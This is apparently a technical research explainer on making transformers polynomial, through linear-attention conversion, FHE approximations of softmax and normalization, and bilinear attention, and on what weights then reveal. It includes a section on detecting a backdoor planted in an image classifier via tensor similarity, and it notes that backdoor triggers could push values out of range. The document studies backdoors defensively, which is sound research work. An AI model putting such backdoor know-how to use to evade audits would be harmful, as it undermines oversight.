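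These weights aren't ratios of polynomials, because the feature maps in use aren't polynomials. Zhang and colleagues tested a map from an earlier method called Hedgehog, which applies softmax to the entries of a single vector:

$$\varphi(q)=\big[\,\mathrm{softmax}(\tilde Wq),\ \mathrm{softmax}(-\tilde Wq)\,\big]$$

If $\tilde Wq=(1,0)$, the four features are 0.73, 0.27, 0.27 and 0.73. The features stay between 0 and 1 however large the query vector is, so they can't be polynomials in the query. An older feature map, T2R, uses ReLU, so the coefficients of the ratio change whenever one of the ReLU's inputs changes sign.

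The change still helps weight-based analysis a little. Softmax applies an exponential to every pair of positions, whereas $\varphi_k(k_j)$ depends only on position $j$. Once the features are known, a head is a ratio of polynomials in the features and the values. In the first layer, one could tabulate the features of every vocabulary token, although rotary embeddings would require a separate table for each position.

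### What the faster models lose

The LoLCATs conversion lowered Llama 3 8B's average score on a set of standard tests, given without examples in the prompt, only from 74.2 to 73.1. But the converted model kept softmax attention over a sliding window of recent tokens. When the two-step method used only existing kinds of linear attention, scores fell by up to 42.4 points on MMLU, a test of exam questions from many subjects.

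Other conversions also keep some softmax. *STILL* (2026) sends the highest-scoring tokens to softmax attention and the rest to linear attention. *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection* (2025) keeps softmax in selected layers. Both are sensible choices for speed, but the remaining softmax still blocks weight-based analysis.

In *RADLADS*, Goldstein, Alcaide and colleagues (2025) converted Qwen2.5 models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters into variants of RWKV, using 350 to 700 million tokens. The largest conversion cost less than $2,000. They describe the converted models' quality as close to the originals'. RWKV's gates and decay rates depend on the input through sigmoids and exponentials, so the converted models are neither polynomials nor ratios of polynomials.

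In *Flexformer* (2026), both Hedgehog and a new learned map nearly restored the performance of RoBERTa (125 million parameters) on language-understanding tests. Formulas that estimate the exponential correctly on average did much worse. Apparently, a converted head doesn't need to approximate the exponential closely if it can learn from the trained model.

Conversion can seriously damage a model while raising its loss only slightly. *Stuck on "A"* (2026) reports on a 600-million-parameter Qwen3 model converted to a gated form of linear attention. After 7,000 steps of training on the original model's predictions, its loss was only 0.128 higher than the original's. Yet it answered just 28.8% of the questions correctly on a Chinese four-choice exam, where guessing scores 25%. It chose "A" 81% of the time, and on 106 of 161 questions it kept the same letter when the options were rotated. The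 paper distinguishes this failure from a loss of knowledge, but checking only the loss would reveal neither.

| Conversion | Starting model | Reported gap | Kind of function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 1.1 points | Neither, because of exponentials |
| Goldstein and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 7B to 72B | "Close" to the original | Neither, because of gates |
| Hedgehog in *Flexformer* | RoBERTa, 125M | Nearly none | Neither, because of exponentials |
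| *Stuck on "A"* | Qwen3, 0.6B | 0.128 in loss | Neither, because of gates |

### Why encrypted data requires polynomials

Homomorphic encryption lets a server run a model on a client's encrypted prompt without decrypting it, and only the client can decrypt the answer. The usual scheme for neural networks, CKKS, supports addition and multiplication but not division, exponentials or comparisons, so softmax and normalization have to be replaced with polynomial approximations.

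Computation on encrypted data is limited mainly by the number of multiplications in a row, called the multiplicative depth. After a limited number of them, the server must refresh the encrypted values with a slow operation called bootstrapping. A polynomial with low depth can still have a very high degree. Squaring $x$ ten times in a row takes only ten multiplications but gives $x^{1024}$. A polynomial can therefore be practical to compute on encrypted data and still have far too many coefficients to study.

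### Approximating the exponential

A polynomial can approximate the exponential well only on a limited range. Suppose all attention scores lie between −2 and 2. The Taylor polynomials of degree 2 and 4 are

$$T_2(x)=1+x+\frac{x^2}{2},\qquad T_4(x)=T_2(x)+\frac{x^3}{6}+\frac{x^4}{24}$$

| $x$ | $e^x$ | $T_2(x)$ | $T_4(x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.0025 | 13 | 31 |
| −2 | 0.135 | 1 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 7.389 | 5 | 7 |
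| 6 | 403.4 | 25 | 115 |

At the upper end of the range, $T_2$ is 2.39 too low and $T_4$ is 0.39 too low. At the lower end, $T_2$ is 0.86 too high and $T_4$ is 0.20 too high. Outside the range, a higher degree can increase the error. At −6, the exponential is almost zero, but $T_2$ gives 13 and $T_4$ gives 31. If two tokens have scores of 0 and −6, softmax gives the second one 0.25% of the attention, while $T_4$, divided by the sum as usual, gives it 97%.

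Taylor polynomials are most accurate near zero. A minimax polynomial has the smallest possible maximum error over the whole range, and the Remez algorithm finds its coefficients. On $[-2,2]$, the minimax polynomial of degree 4 has a maximum error of about 0.02, roughly a twentieth of the Taylor polynomial's. Neither polynomial is guaranteed to be accurate outside the range.

The survey *Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS* (2025) describes another approach, which subtracts the largest score from all the others and uses different polynomials on different parts of the range. The systems it covers can also use other cryptographic tools. For reading a model from its weights, switching between polynomials brings back the problem with ReLU, since one has to run the model to find out which polynomial applies.

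### Llama 3 as a polynomial

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, approximated every non-polynomial function in Llama 3 8B without retraining it. They first rotated the model's internal vectors, using rotations that the weights can absorb. This spreads unusually large entries over many coordinates, which keeps the range of each function's input small. They then measured these ranges on sample text and widened each by a factor of 1.2.

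Softmax needs several stages. The method subtracts a fixed upper estimate of the largest score, divides all scores by $2^k$, and applies a polynomial for the exponential to the smaller numbers. It then reverses the division with an identity that doubles the scores:

$$\mathrm{softmax}(2x)_i=\frac{\mathrm{softmax}(x)_i^2}{\sum_j \mathrm{softmax}(x)_j^2}$$

For scores of 1 and 0, softmax gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Squaring these and dividing by their sum gives 0.88 and 0.12, the softmax weights for scores of 2 and 0. The method repeats this step $k$ times, with $k = 2$ in most layers and $k = 5$ in the last. Each step multiplies the weights by a polynomial approximation of $1/\sqrt{s}$, where $s$ is the sum of their squares, and then squares the results.

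| Function | Total degree in 32 layers | Average per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential in softmax | 279 | 9 |
| Inverse square roots in softmax | 6,976 | 218 |
| Inverse square root in RMSNorm before attention | 7,962 | 249 |
| Inverse square root in RMSNorm before the MLP | 6,741 | 211 |
| SiLU, the activation function in the MLP | 736 | 23 |

A polynomial of relatively low degree can approximate the exponential because the scaling keeps its input between about −5 and 0 for a text of 128 tokens. The inverse square root in normalization needs a polynomial of very high degree because $1/\sqrt{x}$ rises steeply near zero. Normalization is therefore harder to approximate than softmax, even though it is algebraically simpler.

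The approximation raised the loss from 2.539 to 2.549, or the perplexity (the exponential of the loss) from 12.67 to 12.79. The increase is small, but the test covered only 1,016 tokens of Wikipedia text, and the preprint leaves the perplexity of the encrypted model blank. Fan and colleagues also showed that the approximations can be fairly rough. Allowing larger errors cut the total degree of the SiLU polynomials from 2,048 to 736 without worsening the perplexity.

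### Training a model to stay in range

The first polynomial transformer was converted from a model without softmax. In *Converting Transformers to Polynomial Form for Secure Inference Over Homomorphic Encryption*, Zimerman, Baruch and colleagues (2023) trained their language models from scratch with attention weights that are a ReLU of the scores, divided by the square root of the text length. They had tried replacing the ReLU with polynomials, from simple squares to high-degree approximations, but training was unstable. The ReLU model they converted was easier to approximate than a softmax transformer.

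They also tried replacing LayerNorm with BatchNorm, which after training multiplies and shifts each entry by constants. This would have made normalization exactly linear, but the language models failed to train, so they kept LayerNorm and added a loss that penalizes the largest variance in each layer. In trained models the variance had ranged from 1 to $10^9$, far too wide a range for a useful polynomial. In one run, the extra training lowered the largest variance from 3,300 to 300.

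| Stage | Perplexity, 6 layers | Perplexity, 12 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax transformer | 18.98 | 16.89 |
| ReLU attention | 19.07 | 16.98 |
| After range training | 19.15 | 17.15 |
| Fully polynomial | 19.89 | 18.91 |

The total increase corresponds to about 0.05 in loss for the smaller model and 0.11 for the larger one. Most of it comes from the final step, which replaces functions with polynomials, so better approximations might remove much of the increase.

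### Converting softmax into a power

In *PowerSoftmax*, Zimerman, Adir and colleagues (2024) took trained Pythia models with 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters and replaced their softmax attention with the normalized power attention discussed earlier, usually using $p=4$. They trained the modified models for 100 steps, then for about 17,000 more to reduce the ranges of the attention scores and of the inputs to GELU. Finally, they replaced the remaining functions with polynomials.

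The larger model's accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 61.0% to 60.7%. With five examples in the prompt, it fell much further, from 56.8% to 48.7%. Most of the other results were close to the original's, but the researchers did not compare against a softmax model with the same additional training. That training probably explains why the small polynomial model beat its original on five of eight tests without examples. The researchers also did not fully test how well the models generate text.

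Before the last step, the attention weights are ratios of polynomials in the scores. The Goldschmidt method turns the division into multiplications. For a denominator $a$ between 0 and 2,

$$\frac1a=\big(1+(1-a)\big)\big(1+(1-a)^2\big)\big(1+(1-a)^4\big)\cdots$$

With $a=0.5$, the first three factors give 1.992, close to the correct value of 2. Small denominators need many more factors. At $a=0.001$, getting within 0.1% takes 13 factors and a polynomial of degree 8,191. Zimerman and colleagues therefore add a small constant to the denominator to keep it away from zero, and divide it by the number of tokens so that it doesn't grow with the length of the text.

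*CGF-Softmax* (2026) instead rewrites softmax without the division or the search for the largest score. It reports accuracy close to that of exact softmax on vision transformers and one language model.

### Too high a degree to read

PowerSoftmax uses 21 Goldschmidt steps. If each step is one factor of the product, the polynomial for $1/a$ has degree $2^{21}-1$, or about 2 million. The denominator has degree 8 in the layer's input vectors, because each score has degree 2 and the method raises it to the fourth power. One attention head therefore has a degree of about 17 million, compared with 5 for bilinear attention.

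Llama's MLP layers have the same problem. With the average degrees from Fan and colleagues, RMSNorm and the MLP together have a degree of about 10,000. Stacking 32 of these blocks without attention would give a degree of around $10^{128}$. Expanding these polynomials into coefficients would be infeasible, and it would also make them harder to understand, just as a polynomial of degree 249 is harder to understand than the $1/\sqrt{m}$ it approximates.

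The limited range is just as serious, because weight-based analysis should also hold for untested inputs. If a denominator reached 2.1, just above the Goldschmidt product's limit, its 21 factors would give a number with more than 86,000 digits instead of 0.48. Fan and colleagues found similar typical ranges on two general collections of text, but warn that this doesn't guarantee the ranges for every input. A backdoor's trigger could push a value out of range, and the polynomial's coefficients would then describe behaviour the original model doesn't have.

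A polynomial is useful for reading a model from its weights only if it has a low degree and is the model's actual computation. Bilinear layers meet both conditions, and because their polynomial is exact, it holds for every input.

### From softmax to bilinear attention

The closest precedent in interpretability is the conversion of TinyLlama's gated MLPs to bilinear ones. Pearce and colleagues found that switching the gate off at once led to the same final loss as doing it gradually. For attention, one could copy a head's query and key matrices to form a second set, so that the attention pattern starts as the square of the scores. Training could then let the two sets diverge while matching each head's original output, as in LoLCATs.

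Removing the denominator is probably the hardest part. In RoBERTa models trained from scratch, Zimerman and colleagues measured a perplexity of 8.48 with softmax, 8.69 with PowerSoftmax and 9.12 with the ReLU attention of 2023, which doesn't divide by the sum of the weights. They could not train a 32-layer model with that ReLU attention, and suspect that the missing division made training unstable. The power $p=2$, which is the closest to bilinear attention, did worse than powers from 4 to 8. All these comparisons used settings tuned for softmax, and none removed the denominator gradually from a trained model.

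## What can be computed from the weights once the whole transformer is polynomial?

If every layer of a transformer is polynomial, its weights are enough to calculate how similar the whole model is to another, and to list some of its attention weights exactly. Researchers have used such calculations to detect changes in small models, including a backdoor they inserted during training. No one seems to have read a complete algorithm from the weights of a polynomial language model. The polynomial has far too many terms to list, and it isn't clear how to group them into parts a person could understand.

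### A cosine between two models

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues call their measure tensor similarity. It is the ordinary cosine similarity of two vectors, applied to the weight tensors of two models:

$$\mathrm{sim}(A,B)=\frac{\langle A,B\rangle}{\|A\|\,\|B\|}$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the symmetrized tensors, $\langle A,B\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching coefficients, and $\|A\|=\sqrt{\langle A,A\rangle}$. The two models compute the same function up to a positive factor if the score is 1, and up to a negative factor if it is −1.

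Applying the cosine to the raw weights would not work, because different weights can give the same function. The layer from the earlier worked example, with output $x_1^2+4x_1x_2+x_2^2$, can be stored in its original form or in its eigenvector form:

$$L_A=\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad R_A=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad D_A=\begin{pmatrix}1&-2\end{pmatrix}$$

$$L_B=R_B=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix},\quad D_B=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac32&-\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}$$

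The raw weights have a cosine similarity of only 0.46. Both sets give the same symmetric interaction matrix, so their tensor similarity is 1.

A variant of the measure has a simple interpretation in terms of behaviour. It uses the average product of the two models' outputs on random inputs with independent standard normal entries, which for polynomials follows from the coefficients. Dividing by the root mean square of each model's output gives a cosine between the two functions. For two quadratic functions with symmetric interaction matrices $Q$ and $S$, the average is

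$$\mathbb E\big[(x^\top Qx)(x^\top Sx)\big]=2\,\mathrm{tr}(QS)+\mathrm{tr}(Q)\,\mathrm{tr}(S),$$

where the trace, $\mathrm{tr}$, is the sum of the diagonal entries. The term $\mathrm{tr}(QS)$ is the sum of products of matching coefficients, so the plain version of the measure uses only the first part of the formula.

The two versions give different scores for functions that are partly similar. For the example layer and a layer that computes $x_1^2+x_2^2$, the plain version gives $4/\sqrt{20\cdot4}\approx0.45$ and the Gaussian version gives $8/\sqrt{24\cdot8}\approx0.58$.

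### Computing the similarity layer by layer

The full tensor of a deep model is too large to build. Three bilinear layers with 256 inputs and a constant already give about $2\times10^{19}$ coefficients per output. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues therefore go through both models one layer at a time, using a recursion from earlier work by Dooms and colleagues.

After each layer, the recursion stores a small table $G$, called a Gram matrix. Its entry in row $a$ and column $b$ measures how similar the $a$-th output of the first model is to the $b$-th output of the second, as functions of the original input. At the start, $G$ is the identity matrix, because the two models receive the same input. Each bilinear layer then updates it:

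$$E=(L_AGL_B^\top)\odot(R_AGR_B^\top)+(L_AGR_B^\top)\odot(R_AGL_B^\top)$$

$$G_{\text{new}}=D_A\,E\,D_B^\top$$

The first product in $E$ compares $L$ with $L$ and $R$ with $R$. The second compares $L$ with $R$, so swapping $L$ and $R$ in one model doesn't change the result.

For the two versions of the example layer,

$$L_AL_B^\top=\begin{pmatrix}4&-2\\1&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad R_AR_B^\top=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

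Because $L_B$ equals $R_B$, both products in $E$ are the same, and their sum is

$$E=\begin{pmatrix}16&0\\2&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad D_AED_B^\top=20.$$

Comparing each version with itself also gives 20, so the similarity is $20/\sqrt{20\cdot20}=1$. In a deeper model, the new Gram matrix would replace the identity at the next layer. After the last layer, the sum of the Gram matrix's diagonal entries gives the inner product of the two models. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of layers, although the number of coefficients in the full tensor grows much faster than exponentially.

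Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues define tensor similarity with the Gaussian average, but this recursion leaves out the second part of that average. In the example, it gives $2\,\mathrm{tr}(QS)=20$, while the Gaussian average is 24. The guarantee still holds for a single layer, since both versions give 1 exactly when the functions agree up to a positive factor, but deeper models have a more serious problem.

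### Identical functions can score 0

Two deep models that compute the same function don't always get a score of 1 from the recursion. Consider two ways to compute $x_1^2x_2^2$ with two bilinear layers:

- Model A computes $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$ in its first layer and multiplies them in its second.
- Model B computes $x_1x_2$ in its first layer and squares it in its second.

The recursion starts by comparing the outputs of the first layers. The polynomial $x_1x_2$ shares no term with $x_1^2$ or $x_2^2$, so the Gram matrix contains only zeros. The second step multiplies these zeros by the remaining weights, so the final score is 0. The true Gaussian score is 1, since the final outputs are always equal.

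This is because the recursion symmetrizes each layer separately. The full tensor has four input indices, two for each input of the second layer, and there are six ways to arrange two 1s and two 2s among them. All six correspond to the same product $x_1^2x_2^2$. Model A has coefficients at the arrangements 1122 and 2211, and model B has them at the other four. Symmetrizing layer by layer can swap the two indices within a pair, or swap the pairs, but it can't move an index from one pair to the other, so it covers only 8 of the 24 reorderings. With three layers it covers 128 of 40,320.

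A more realistic case is a model with a residual stream, which can often do the same calculation in either of two layers. Suppose the stream has three entries, and one layer adds $x_1x_2$ to the third entry while the other adds nothing. The output is the same whichever layer adds the term. But if the first layer adds it in one model and the second layer adds it in the other, the recursion gives a score of about 0.80 over the three output entries.

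Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues don't symmetrize the full tensor, because that would require building it. They say that a good similarity measure should not depend on how a model distributes a mechanism across its layers, but theirs does for deep models. A score of 1 still proves that two models compute the same function up to a positive factor, but two models with a lower score may do so too.

Checking whether two polynomial models are identical takes little compute and doesn't require tensor similarity. Two different polynomials have zero probability of agreeing on an input sampled from a Gaussian, so comparing the models' outputs on one such input is enough, apart from rounding error. Tensor similarity is more useful for measuring how far apart two models are and for finding which outputs differ.

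### Detecting a backdoor

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested the measure on a classifier with a single bilinear layer, where the problem with depth does not arise. They trained it on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, and then inserted a backdoor by drawing a small black diamond in the upper-right corner of 10% of the training images and changing their labels to 9. The model classified 96% of images with the diamond as 9, and its accuracy on normal test images was still 81%.

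They compared checkpoints from before and after the insertion using several similarity measures. For each measure, they calculated a separation score, the average similarity between checkpoints from the same period minus the average similarity between checkpoints from different periods.

| What the measure compares | Separation score |
|---|---|
| Outputs on normal images | 0.09 |
| Raw weights | 0.15 |
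| Weight tensors | 0.24 |
| Weight tensors, digit 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

The outputs on images with the diamond separate the two periods best, but you can compare them only if you already know the trigger. Tensor similarity requires no images. The digit-9 score uses only the slice of the tensor that determines the output for 9. Someone who didn't know which digit the backdoor affects could calculate all ten slices and look for the one that changed most.

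This is an advantage over testing, but the method needs a checkpoint from before the backdoor, so an auditor who receives only the finished model can't use it. Harmless training also changes a model's tensor, and Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues give no separation score for the same amount of harmless training. The digit-9 slice shows which answer changed but not which images trigger the change. The slice's eigenvectors might reveal the diamond, since Pearce and colleagues recovered a target image from a classifier this way, but Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues report no such test. They conclude that their experiments show the method can detect changes better than they show which parts of the model cause them.

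### Following a model through training

Another experiment with house numbers shows how well slices can locate a change. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a classifier on the digits 0 to 4, then added the remaining digits one at a time. They continued training on the full set as a control, then removed the 9s, and finally brought them back.

Based on the digit-9 slice, the stages fell into two groups, those with 9s in the training data and those without. The group without 9s included the late stage in which the model forgot the digit. The similarity between the groups was close to zero. The control stage fell in the group with 9s, so continued training alone didn't produce a change of this kind. Comparing raw weights, or comparing outputs with a standard similarity measure, gave a much weaker signal.

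We can also subtract one model's tensor from another's to get the tensor of the difference between their functions. The researchers used a classifier from a separate training run with a different random starting point. They took its tensor after it learned the digit 9 and subtracted its tensor from before, which gave a tensor for "learning 9". The similarity between this tensor and the checkpoints of the original run fell when the original model forgot the digit and recovered when it learned the digit again. Subtracting raw weights from separate runs would be much less meaningful, because each run arranges its hidden units differently.

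In a third experiment, a single bilinear layer learned to add two numbers modulo 113, that is, to find the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. Networks trained on this task often memorize the training examples first and learn the general rule much later, a delay called grokking. Accuracy on held-out examples jumped suddenly, but tensor similarity showed that the layer kept reorganizing after the jump. The known solution to this task relies on Fourier frequencies, and those in the layer's weights settled only near the end of training.

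According to its description, the addition model includes normalization layers, which a weight tensor can't represent. Normalization before the bilinear layer wouldn't be a problem here, because every input has two ones and 224 zeros, and therefore the same length. Normalization after it, like the final normalization of a language model, wouldn't change which answer scores highest.

### What Gaussian inputs say about text

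A Gaussian average gives weight to all directions of the input space, but in a language model with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, the input vector at each position is always one of 4,096 embeddings. A random vector with 256 entries will hardly ever be close to any of them.

Models that agree on every possible text can therefore have a low similarity. For example, suppose a vocabulary has two tokens, with embeddings $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The functions $x_1^2+4x_1x_2+x_2^2$ and $x_1^2+x_2^2$ both give 1 for either token, because $x_1x_2$ is zero at both embeddings, but their similarity is only 0.58, or 0.45 with the plain version of the measure.

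Two models can also have a high similarity and still differ in an important way. Suppose a linear model gives each of 4,096 tokens a score of 1, and a second model does the same except for one token, which it scores −1. If each token has its own input entry, the similarity is $4{,}094/4{,}096\approx0.9995$. That token could be a rare one that triggers a backdoor. Only a similarity of exactly 1 rules out every difference apart from overall scale.

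Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested how much the choice of inputs matters in a small task. They trained one-layer bilinear models to find the second-largest of four numbers, using nine distributions of numbers, and checked how well tensor similarity predicted the similarity of the models' outputs on those distributions. The correlation was above 0.9 for eight of the nine.

In the exception, the last of the four numbers was always −10, and the correlation was only 0.61. The last number could almost never be the second-largest, so many of the weights had no effect on the answer, but tensor similarity still counted them. Text seems closer to this case than to the other eight, because embeddings also cover only a small part of the input space. The other eight distributions gave higher correlations, but on six of them the models reached an accuracy of only about 50% or less, because those six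 are symmetric around zero and a bilinear layer without biases can't distinguish an input from its negative.

### Comparing checkpoints of a language model

The only language model in the study is the small two-layer polynomial transformer without MLPs. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues saved 101 checkpoints during its training, with most of them early on, and compared every pair with five measures:

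- the final residual stream vectors on ordinary text
- the logits on ordinary text
- the logits on random Gaussian inputs
- the raw weights
- the weight tensors

They also tracked the ratio between how well the model predicted the last token of short sequences that are frequent in the training data and how well it predicted the last token of sequences from held-out text. This ratio kept changing through most of training. The existing measures separated only the earliest checkpoints from the rest, while tensor similarity divided training into several periods with sharp transitions between them.

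It is hard to say how much this division means. The researchers didn't identify what the model learned in each period, or show that the transitions match when the model gained particular abilities. With two layers, some of the change could come from the model moving a calculation from one layer to the other, which lowers the score without changing the function. Changes that affect only vectors far from any embedding would also lower the score.

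The measure based on random Gaussian inputs is a useful check on tensor similarity. If tensor similarity were the exact Gaussian average, the two should agree apart from sampling error and the model's final division by a scalar. If the remark that existing measures blur the later checkpoints also applies to the Gaussian measure, the two disagree substantially. The missing terms in the recursion and the separate symmetrization of each layer could both contribute to the disagreement. Sampling error could also be large, because a few unusually long input vectors dominate the average in a polynomial of degree 25. The published recursion covers only bilinear layers, and the study doesn't write out the version for attention with a causal mask and rotary embeddings.

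### Exact attention tables for the first layer

The first layer of the same language model can be read more directly because it has no softmax or normalization. A head's attention weight between two tokens depends only on those tokens and the distance between them. For each head and distance, one could calculate a 4,096 × 4,096 table of attention weights, about 16.8 million numbers, which would be the same in every text. In a softmax model, such a table could contain only the scores before the softmax.

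One could also trace the head's effect on the output. The head multiplies the attention weight by the source token's value vector, and the unembedding turns the result into a fixed list of logits. Apart from the final division, whose size depends only on the first token of the text, these logits are the exact amounts by which a source token at a given distance raises or lowers the score of each possible next token along the direct path. Elhage and colleagues described similar three-token patterns in attention-only models, but one could not read the final attention weights from their tables.

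The second layer is much harder because its input vectors contain information from other positions. In bilinear attention, each term multiplies two copies of the vector at the current position $i$ by three copies of the vector at an earlier position $j$. After the first layer, each of these five copies may contain a contribution from another position, so a single term in the second layer can involve up to seven tokens. Even with this small vocabulary, there are about $2\times10^{25}$ ordered combinations of seven tokens.

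### Exact word contributions in a text classifier

A polynomial model's answer can also be divided exactly among the words of its input. Tongloy and colleagues did this with their text classifier, which becomes a polynomial once they hold its denominators constant at their values for one input. They also hold constant the numbers it uses to compute the average word vector.

The result is a polynomial in the word amplitudes, the factors that multiply each word's embedding. Two blocks of bilinear attention and bilinear MLPs have degree 100, and the squares in the output raise the degree to 200.

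The method for dividing the answer is called integrated gradients. It starts with all amplitudes at zero, increases them together to their true values, and records how much each word contributes to the change along the way. If $F(a)$ is the probability of a class minus the fixed share that the class would receive without any information, the contribution of word $t$ is

$$e_t=a_t\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_t}(\alpha a)\,d\alpha.$$

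Each word's share of a product is proportional to the number of times the word appears in it. For $a_1^2a_2$ with both amplitudes equal to 1, the first word's share is 2/3 and the second's is 1/3.

For most networks, one can only approximate this integral by evaluating the gradient at many points, but a standard rule with $m$ points is exact for polynomials up to degree $2m-1$, so 100 points are enough for a gradient of degree 199. In the experiments, the contributions added up to $F(a)$ with an error of at most $10^{-13}$. For a softmax transformer of the same size, even with 4,096 points, the typical error was about $10^{-7}$ and the largest was 0.03.

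An exact sum doesn't guarantee that the contributions identify the most important words. Tongloy and colleagues tested this by deleting the word with the largest contribution, which changed the answer in 44% of cases. Using integrated gradients to choose the word changed the softmax transformer's answer in 31% of cases. But a much simpler method, which multiplies each amplitude by the ordinary gradient, reached 43% on both the polynomial model and a model that just averages word embeddings.

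Treating the denominators as constant is part of the problem, because deleting a word changes them. In one test case, the model classifies whether "men play hockey" implies or contradicts "aliens play". It predicts a contradiction, and "aliens" is the only word whose deletion changes the prediction. Yet the contribution of "aliens" is only 0.055, compared with 0.180 for the marker between the two sentences. The contributions also vary between training runs. When three runs gave the same answer, two of them agreed on the top word in only about 59% of cases.

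This method also can't work from the weights alone, because it needs a run of the model to supply the denominators. The polynomial makes the arithmetic exact, but the results hold for only one input at a time, as with frozen attention patterns.

### Putting GELU or softmax back

To test whether the polynomial form matters for these explanations, Tongloy and colleagues used the real-valued models whose accuracies appeared earlier, with GELU or softmax in place of the polynomial parts. The table shows how well the contributions identify important words in each version.

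| Attention | MLP | Deleting the top word changes the answer | Deleting the five lowest words changes the answer | Top words that people also highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared scores | Bilinear | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| Squared scores | GELU | 27% | 11% | 46% |
| Softmax | Bilinear | 15% | 25% | 37% |
| Softmax | GELU | 17% | 23% | 39% |
| Words in random order | | 5–6% | 17–20% | 35% |

A good ranking has a high value in the third column and a low one in the fourth. Replacing the bilinear MLP with GELU made the ranking worse on all three measures, although accuracy fell by less than two points. With softmax, the five words ranked least important changed the answer more often than five random words did.

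The softmax results are poor evidence about softmax itself, because the softmax versions trained badly without LayerNorm. Tongloy and colleagues therefore rely on the GELU comparison, but it covers only one task and three training runs per version. Overlap with the words that people highlighted is also a weak measure, because ranking the words from last to first gives an overlap of 58.5%, higher than any model's in the table.

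Freezing the denominators works less well with softmax because the exponentials in the numerators remain, whereas a polynomial model is left with nothing that grows faster than high powers. The researchers tested this on the separate softmax transformer with LayerNorm, holding its denominators constant too. As the word vectors grew from zero to their full length, the values became too large for the computer to represent on most inputs. The calculation gave finite contributions with the correct sum on only 4.5% of the test examples.

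### Too many terms to list

The two-layer language model has degree 25, and twelve blocks with bilinear attention and bilinear MLPs have degree $10^{12}$. Grouping the terms by their path through the model shortens the list, but it is still too long. With eight heads per layer, each vector entering the second layer is a sum of nine parts, one from the embedding and one from each first-layer head. Each second-layer head multiplies five such vectors, which gives $9^5=59{,}049$ combinations. The whole model has $8\cdot59{,}049+9=472{,}401$ kinds of path, without counting positions separately.

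For comparison, an attention-only softmax model of the same shape has 81 paths when its attention patterns are frozen. The polynomial model has many more because its paths also include the calculation of the attention patterns. The additional paths therefore contain useful information, though some are duplicates because swapping the two sets of queries and keys makes no difference. There are still too many for a person to study one by one, even though this model has only two layers and no MLPs.

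In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Shlegeris and Greenblatt recall that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, tried expanding networks into terms of different degrees around 2022 but never published the experiments. The work apparently used ordinary networks rather than polynomial ones. Computational problems began with the third-order terms, and by the fifth order the calculations were hard to make efficient enough to run, even after the team had written a lot of code for them.

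Greenblatt now thinks this was probably the wrong strategy, because the terms don't match how models work. Shlegeris and Greenblatt suspect that any simpler, higher-level description of a transformer than its basic arithmetic may lose a lot of information. They contrast this with biology, where proteins are natural units because the parts of a protein interact much more with each other than with anything else. They see no similar reason for a network's activations to form separate clusters.

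Their objection applies to polynomial transformers too. An exact expansion removes the error of approximating GELU or softmax, but it doesn't reduce the number of terms or make them more meaningful. Bilinear layers do have some structure that the Redwood experiments could not use, such as the eigenvectors that explained a large part of many features in Pearce and colleagues' language models. There is little evidence so far on whether similar structure exists across several layers.

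The researcher who ran the comparison of 500-million-parameter models, and who also worked on tensor similarity, said in September 2026 that he could not interpret even a polynomial transformer the size of GPT-2 Small. He was trying to work out how such models perform one language task and a few simple algorithmic tasks, and found it very hard despite their mathematical advantages. In his view, polynomial models are the easier case, so if a method fails on them, the researcher using it is confused about something more basic than softmax or normalization.

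Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues propose comparing individual paths through a model as the next step. Tensor similarity could then show which of the many paths do nearly the same thing, so researchers could study those paths as a group. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also suggest extending this to models with bilinear MLPs, where it might uncover mechanisms that attention-only models don't have.
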